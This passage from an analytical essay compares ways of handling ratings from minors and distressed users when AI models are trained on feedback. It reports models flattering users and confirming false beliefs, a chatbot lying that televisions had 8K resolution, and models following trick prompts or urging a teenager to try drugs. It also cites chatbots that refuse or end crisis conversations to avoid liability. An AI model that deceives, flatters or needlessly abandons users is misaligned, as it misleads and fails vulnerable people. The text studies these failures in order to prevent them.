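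A public panel could supply some of the legitimacy that the others lack. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a small model on the result. The participants were all adults, and they gave general opinions about how an AI should behave. A majority of calm adults could easily vote for blunt honesty towards people in crisis, repeating the empathy gap on a larger scale. The panel would need members who had been through a crisis and, if its rules covered 15-year-olds, some 15-year-olds. Members would also need to see how users fared after different replies, information that belongs to the developer.

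## Practical designs and what each one costs

The developer needs a way to carry out a rule for vulnerable users' ratings, whoever has the authority to set it. The possible designs differ in which errors they correct, what they require the developer to know about the user, and whose judgement replaces the user's. Researchers have tested several of them on language models, but hardly ever with ratings from minors or people in crisis.

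### Leaving ratings out

The simplest design excludes ratings from minors' accounts or from conversations that a detector flags as a crisis. Training then doesn't reward the model for pleasing people whose approval is likely to mislead. The model instead learns how to treat those people from everyone else's ratings.

An age rule requires only the user's age band, which companies already estimate with some error, but it discards reliable ratings along with doubtful ones. A crisis flag fits the problem better if the detector works.

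Suppose users rate 300,000 conversations, and one in 300 involves severe vulnerability, the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the severe cases (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (95% specificity).

| | Severe cases | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 14,950 | 15,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 284,050 | 284,150 |

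The detector flags about 5.3% of all ratings, and only about 6% of those come from severe cases, so there are nearly 17 false alarms for every correct flag. Specificity would have to reach 99.7% for half the flags to be correct.

These errors do little harm if the developer only leaves the flagged ratings out of training and the false alarms fall at random. The developer then loses 5% of ordinary ratings, and the random error in its estimates grows by less than 3%. But if a tenth of all conversations concern grief, illness or family quarrels, and all the false alarms come from those, the developer loses half its ratings on these subjects.

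The same errors do much more harm if a flag changes the service. If the assistant gives a helpline number and ends every flagged conversation, 14,950 people lose a conversation for no good reason, and the 900 in serious trouble may lose theirs when they most need it. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) criticises chatbots that avoid liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis. Several of its contributors worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, but the criticism holds for anyone who has nobody else to talk to. A detector accurate enough for deciding which ratings to drop may therefore be far too crude for deciding what a user sees.

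Exclusion also removes complaints. About a fifth of the ratings in the Claude data were thumbs down. At that rate, the 1,000 severe cases would produce 200 complaints, and the detector would remove 180 of them. The remaining 20 would be among nearly 57,000 complaints from other users and would probably go unnoticed. The removed complaints would also be hard to replace. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, often struggled to explain what was wrong with a reply, and one said they seldom gave AI any feedback.

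The 100 severe cases that the detector misses also matter. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target gullible users from cues that no developer would have looked for. A model trained after this kind of exclusion could learn to flatter the missed users in particular, because among severe cases only their approval still counts.

### Giving ratings less weight

A developer can instead keep a rating but multiply its influence on the reward model by a weight, w:

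loss = −Σ w log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A is the reply the rater chose, B is the one they rejected, and the sum runs over all comparisons. If every w is 1, this is the ordinary training penalty. The best-fitting gap between two replies' scores is still the logarithm of the ratio of their votes, with each vote now multiplied by its weight.

Suppose 100 people compare a validating reply with a candid one, and 20 of them are in distress. The validating reply is the choice of 18 of those 20 and 36 of the other 80. The last column is again for a model that starts out giving each reply half the time, with β at 2.

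| Weight on the 20 | Votes for validating | Votes for candid | Score gap | Validating share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 46 | +0.16 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 40.5 | 44.5 | −0.09 | 45% |
| 0 | 36 | 44 | −0.20 | 40% |

A weight of one half produces a tie here, whereas the earlier example, where 60 of the 100 raters were in distress, required a weight of about 7%. If everyone who sends a certain message is in distress, the weight changes nothing, because halving both totals leaves their ratio the same. A single weight for all distressed users therefore has the least effect on the messages where distress is most common.

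The developer also has to choose the number. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing it on evidence about the rating itself, such as whether the rater is consistent and whether people's answers to the item change with its wording. This avoids labelling anyone as vulnerable, but ratings that consistently reflect despair would still pass the test.

Other methods estimate the weights from the pattern of choices. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates the probability that the reported choice in each comparison matches the true preference. A value of 1 keeps the comparison, one half makes it uninformative, and 0 reverses it. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and identifies the minority that doesn't fit. Among pupils who can't face school, that minority could be the bullied ones, and the method might then reverse their preference for being asked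 what happened.

Reweighting works on ordinary data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports good results for reward models trained on real human preferences. But it can have side effects that especially harm people in crisis. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), researchers reweighted comparisons to remove biases from a reward model, and its accuracy on one safety test fell by 44.1 percentage points. When they looked for the cause, they found that the method had reduced the weight of comparisons in which a full answer beat a refusal. A developer who discounts distressed users' ratings could accidentally do the same, since those ratings may include much of the evidence that people in crisis dislike being turned away.

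### Giving some people more weight

Weights can also rise above 1, for people whom pooled ratings serve badly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how training choices affect each person's welfare. They assume that preferences depend on a fixed list of features of the replies, and that users send the same mix of messages that raters saw. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons affects people, on average, as if it answered each message by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice, so distressed users who are excluded from the ratings are never picked.

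A developer could instead set a floor for everyone's welfare. The researchers measure welfare relative to a model that chooses between two replies by coin toss. They show that setting a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

Suppose 5% of the pupils who can't face school are being bullied. Being asked what happened is worth 29 points more to them than study tips, while the tips are worth 2 points more than the question to the other pupils. Always giving the tips maximizes total welfare, since 95 × 2 exceeds 5 × 29, but it leaves each bullied pupil 14.5 points worse off than a coin toss between the two responses would. If the floor is zero, meaning no group may do worse than the coin toss, the assistant has to ask the question at least half the time. The bullied pupils need only about 1.3 times their normal weight to bring this about, because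 they care so much about which response they get. The other pupils lose their one-point advantage over the coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to preferences they had estimated for 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment. Ordinary training left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. The floors prevented that, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. The researchers acknowledge that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

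A developer can also give people more influence by spending more on finding out what they want. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a company that can afford human labels for only some comparisons and lets an AI guess the rest. Their method buys the label with the largest estimated benefit, which is roughly

expected improvement × priority × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

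Current accuracy measures how well the existing labels represent a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower ρ gives more weight to people whom the labels represent badly. With ρ at −5, the same improvement counts about four times as much for someone at 0.6 as for someone at 0.9. Doubling the priority of the person at 0.6 makes it count about eight times as much.

The researchers tested this mostly on invented people with synthetic preferences. With human labels for a fifth of the comparisons, the trained models closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between using only AI guesses and using only true labels. When everyone's improvements otherwise counted equally, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people gave that tenth over a third of the labels. This made their data more accurate and the worst-represented people's data less accurate. But in the two datasets where the researchers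 compared four settings, changing the priorities moved each measure of the trained model by at most 0.13 percentage points, so better labels mattered more than the exact choice of whom to favour.

Both methods treat users' preferences as a measure of what is good for them. They would help the bullied pupils, who know what they need. But for a user who wants a false belief confirmed, a welfare floor would guarantee more confirmation, and extra labels would teach the model more precisely how that user wants it phrased.

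### Counting complaints but not approval

A developer could drop the thumbs up from flagged conversations and keep the thumbs down. The evidence gives some reason to trust complaints more. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o update that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", while user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Claude users who regretted acting on its advice also tended to rate the conversation badly. Because this design discards praise and keeps criticism, it avoids the concern that a company treating the two ratings differently is keeping only the ones it likes.

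Unfortunately, candid replies draw complaints too. Suppose 100 distressed users receive a validating reply and another 100 receive a candid one. The validating reply gets 30 thumbs up and 2 thumbs down, and the candid reply gets 15 up and 8 down. If every rating counts, the validating reply leads by a net 28 to 7. Counting only complaints narrows its lead to −2 against −8, so the rule reduces the advantage of flattery but doesn't remove it.

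The developer would do better to read the conversations behind these complaints, where it has permission, than to penalise the responses automatically. In the detection example, about 3,200 of the 15,850 flagged ratings would be thumbs down, few enough for a small team to review. A reader could tell a user who was angry at being contradicted from one who asked for help and got a scripted reply. The reader's judgement would then count, but only for conversations that a user had complained about.

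A filter can also screen reactions instead of people. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system in which a language model first checks whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, rejecting sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort alone. If the reaction passes, the model scores the assistant's work from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right). This would remove the thumbs up that a distressed user gives just to say thank you, without anyone having to detect distress. But it would keep the approval of a user who writes that the assistant was right about their relatives plotting against them, because that is a clear verdict.

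### Asking again later

Delayed ratings correct for short-sightedness by replacing a user's first judgement of a conversation with one made after they have seen some of its consequences. If the developer asks a random sample of users for these ratings, it doesn't need to know who was vulnerable, only how to reach people again.

For assistants that give personal advice, Anderson and colleagues propose asking users who opt in follow-up questions days or weeks later, for instance about regret or progress towards a goal. Companies would use the answers only to evaluate models until researchers had validated the measures, and would then use them for training too. The proposal also includes signals that are easier to collect. A developer could score single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement, or train a model to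 predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out.

Critics object that such follow-ups are noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. That reply is fair for adults who opt in, but a parent could see a message asking a teenager about an earlier conversation.

The people harmed may also be the least likely to answer a follow-up. Suppose advice harmed 100 of 1,000 users, and 5% of those harmed reply, compared with 20% of the others. The developer receives 185 answers, 5 of them from people who were harmed, and concludes that the harm rate is under 3% when it is 10%. Judging by the Claude records, some of the people who answer will also still hold the false belief that the assistant confirmed.

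### Simulating hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, presents a way to get some of the benefit of hindsight without waiting. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated customer who wanted, say, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. In ordinary training, the customer rated the conversation right after deciding what to buy. In hindsight training, the customer rated it after a language model told them whether the product met the requirement.

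Ordinary training taught the chatbot to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. In the table, benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
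| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On immediate ratings, the two chatbots looked the same. The deception showed only after people learned what they had bought.

Hindsight helps because the chatbot can no longer get a good rating by making the customer too optimistic. This works even with simulated outcomes, as long as the simulator does not see what the chatbot told the customer. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot's statements cannot cause them. The benefit also carried over to other tests, although sycophancy fell only slightly.

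Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, but for the user who thinks their friends hate them, the simulator would have to guess what the friends would say if asked. If it nearly always predicted a reconciliation, training would reward advice to ask the friends, even for users whose friends had left them out on purpose. The simulator's assumptions about how friendships work would then replace the user's. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, long-term consequences need more adaptive simulation.

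In the test with people, only those who bought something learned how their choice had turned out, so someone talked out of a purchase never discovered what they had missed. Neither did the travellers in the booking simulation. A teenager whom an assistant discourages from confiding in a teacher would not find out either, so a simulator for personal advice would also need to show people the outcomes of the options they rejected.

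### Clinicians, parents and young people as raters

A panel of proxies can correct false beliefs that a user would never regret. The panel needs the conversation, or a realistic invented one, and enough background to judge it. Its members' judgement directly replaces the user's, so their disagreements matter.

Clinicians can disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists trained in the United States rated 360 AI responses on mental health after extensive practice with a shared scale. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement. The study attributes this to principled differences over what an assistant should do, which more rater training would not remove. If one psychiatrist prioritizes safety and another engagement, their average score may describe a reply that neither would give.

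Clinicians may agree better about particular effects of a reply. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 replies. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. With so few replies, the figure for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Developers most need clinicians to recognise endorsement, because an assistant that soothes people without endorsing their false beliefs is working as it should.

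Cost need not rule out a panel. In the same study, language models matched the experts' average judgements fairly well, so they could extend a panel's work to many more replies, though they could also repeat its oversights. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few trusted labels to correct a reward model trained on a large body of unreliable feedback. In its examples, models trained without the correction followed prompts designed to trick them, and one wrote messages persuading a teenager to try drugs. The correction lowered the inflated scores that such replies had received. But the method treats departures from the trusted labels as noise, so if the psychiatrists had supplied the labels, the result would depend on which of them the developer trusted.

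The evidence on parents and youth panels is less direct. Relatives mostly miss a patient's unusual wishes, and adults and adolescents put different values on the same health problems, so parents would probably be poor judges of what comforts a 14-year-old, though they might notice risks that the 14-year-old overlooks. Older teenagers' judgments would probably be closer to the 14-year-old's. A panel of 17-year-olds could rate invented conversations, which would protect real users' privacy and let the developer leave out material too upsetting for the panel. But the panelists would be calm while judging, so they could underrate the relief that a reply brings a distressed user.

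### Standards that ratings cannot override

A written standard can forbid an assistant from confirming a delusion, however much users like such replies. How the developer enforces the standard matters as much as its wording, because if a reply only loses points for breaking it, enough user approval can offset the loss.

Suppose users in distress give an average rating of 9 to a reply that confirms a delusion, 7 to a warm reply that does not, and 3 to a cold correction. With a 1-point penalty for breaking the standard, the first reply still scores highest, at 8. If the standard works as a gate, the first reply is excluded, and of the remaining two, users' ratings favour the warm one, which is probably the right result. A gate leaves users a say in everything it does not forbid and requires almost no knowledge about them. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour would work the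 same way for whole models.

The gate needs a judge that recognises violations, including borderline ones like those that got past the filters in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Standards are also easiest to write for extreme cases. A developer can forbid a model from encouraging someone to stop essential medication, but can't easily specify how much sympathy it should offer a user whose friends went out without them. A developer that tries is imposing its own taste, as OpenAI may be doing when it forbids a kind of warmth that many adolescents say they prefer.

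### Reward models that reveal disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply. A developer can then choose replies by the scores near the bottom of that range instead of by the average.

Suppose a validating reply has an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2, and a gentler, more candid one has an average of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The validating reply scores higher on average, but at the tenth percentile, about 1.28 standard deviations below the average, it scores −1.56 and the candid reply scores 0.22.

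The researchers tested this on the same dangerous requests as their ordinary reward models. One version of their model preferred the dangerous reply 32.1% of the time when they used its average scores and 13.4% when they used the bottom of the range. It recognised helpful answers to harmless questions equally well either way. The models also helped detect when something unrecorded was influencing the raters. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when everyone had judged helpfulness and 77% when everyone had judged harm, but only 53% when the data mixed the two.

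The developer does not have to identify vulnerable users for this, which is a great advantage because detectors are so unreliable. But a cautious developer penalises every reply that raters disagree about. Bullied pupils badly need the question that other pupils find intrusive, so its scores also vary widely, and the developer would replace it with something bland. Choosing by the bottom of the range gives the most dissatisfied raters something close to a veto, whether or not they are the ones at risk.

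Developers could also train separate reward models, and it makes more sense to divide them by what they predict than by type of user. A model for distressed users would learn to reward whatever those users approve of. Instead, one model could predict whether a reply comforts the user, another whether it is accurate, and a third whether the user will regret it. The developer would then have to decide openly how much each prediction counts.

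### Deciding on the trade-off after training

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares building a preference into training with first learning accurate probabilities and applying the preference afterwards.

Suppose a model predicts the probability that a draft reply reinforces a false belief. The system should block the reply if this probability exceeds

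threshold = cost of wrongly blocking ÷ (cost of wrongly blocking + cost of wrongly allowing)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly allowing the reply is nine times as bad, as it might be in a crisis, the threshold is 10%. The developer can use the same predictions in both situations and change only the threshold.

The alternative is to make missed harms count more during training. Gans shows that this can lead a model to learn less about the differences between cases. Suppose accurate training would give two draft replies probabilities of 2% and 14%. Weighted training, combined with the usual controls that pull predictions towards the middle, might produce 7% and 9%. With a threshold of 10%, the system would allow both replies, and no later adjustment could restore the lost distinction. Gans's result depends on conditions that don't always hold, and the paper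 is purely theoretical.

He applies a related argument to training on human ratings. Building a preference into the model improves its answers if the goal is stable and the reward model measures it correctly, but if the goal varies between users or over time, a model trained heavily on one trade-off becomes less useful for the others. The right balance between comfort and candour varies, even for one person between a bad night and the next morning. That favours keeping the trade-off outside the model, where outsiders can inspect it and the developer can revise it, although a new owner could revise it just as easily.

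Gans also describes an exception for cases where handling probabilities takes too much effort, and a simpler tool with the preference built in can serve people better. People often use probabilities badly. Radiologists, for example, have overridden accurate AI predictions with worse judgements of their own. A distressed user should not have to compare risk estimates, so the system would need to apply the threshold for them. This would require it to recognise a crisis during the conversation, and the 17 false alarms for each correct flag would then affect the service as well as the training data. The harm would be modest if a flag only made the assistant slower to agree, but much greater if it ended the conversation.

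### Letting users decide in advance

Users could also decide, while calm, which of their later ratings should count. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) suggests borrowing the advance directive from community crisis care. A chatbot would help users prepare something similar when they first came to it for mental health support, and could later use their answers to suggest people to contact offline.

That proposal concerns replies, but the idea would extend to ratings. A user could choose "don't train on my ratings from bad nights" or "ask me the next day first". The developer would still have to recognise bad nights unless the user marked them. With the second option, a false alarm would only lead to one unnecessary question.

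Few people change settings. If 5% of the 1,000 severely vulnerable users in the detection example had left an instruction, the default would still decide for the other 950. A sensible default might be to hold ratings from flagged conversations until the user confirms them, but many would then lapse because users never answered. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels steer people even when users are free to choose, and want companies to audit both.

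Even a user who knows from past crises what to expect can decide only whether their own ratings count. If every user who had come to distrust flattery withdrew their crisis ratings, the remaining ratings would come from users who still trusted it, and the model would use those ratings to learn how to answer everyone, including those who withdrew.

### The designs compared

The table lists each design's main weakness when the people at risk are minors or in distress. The last column gives the evidence for each design, which mostly comes from other users or tasks.

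| Design | Error it corrects | What it must know about the user | Main weakness | Whose judgement it installs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by age or crisis flag | Misleading approval | Age, or that a crisis is under way | Removes complaints too | The remaining users' | Proposed; related filters tested in simulation |
| Reduced weight | Misleading approval | The same, and how far distress distorts choices | Does least where distress is most common | Whoever sets the weight | Reweighting tested on general preference data |
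| Extra weight or a welfare floor | Neglect of a minority's needs | Group membership and strength of preference | Takes mistaken preferences at face value | Whoever sets the priorities | Tested on annotators' choices and invented people |
| Counting complaints only | Misleading approval | That a crisis is under way | Candid replies draw complaints too | The complaining users', and any reviewer's | Proposed |
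| Delayed ratings | Short-sightedness | How to reach the user again | Harmed users may not answer, and false beliefs last | The user's own, later | Proposed for personal advice |
| Simulated hindsight | Misplaced optimism | The facts that decide the outcome | Human relationships are hard to simulate | The simulator's | Tested on shopping and similar advice |
| Proxy raters | False beliefs and short-sightedness | The conversation and its background | Experts disagree, and calm people underrate relief | The panel's | Clinicians tested as raters; indirect evidence on parents and youth panels |
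| Written standard as a gate | Approval of clearly harmful replies | Very little | Borderline replies slip through | Whoever writes the standard | In company use; filters had mixed results in simulation |
| Uncertainty-aware reward model | Hidden disagreement | Nothing | Drops replies that only a few people need | The most dissatisfied raters' | Tested on dangerous requests |
| Trade-off applied after training | One fixed balance for everyone | The user's situation during the conversation | Detection errors change the service | Whoever sets the threshold | Theory only |
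| Advance choice by the user | Crisis ratings the user would disown | The instruction, and when it applies | Few people will leave one | The user's own, earlier | Proposed for replies, not ratings |
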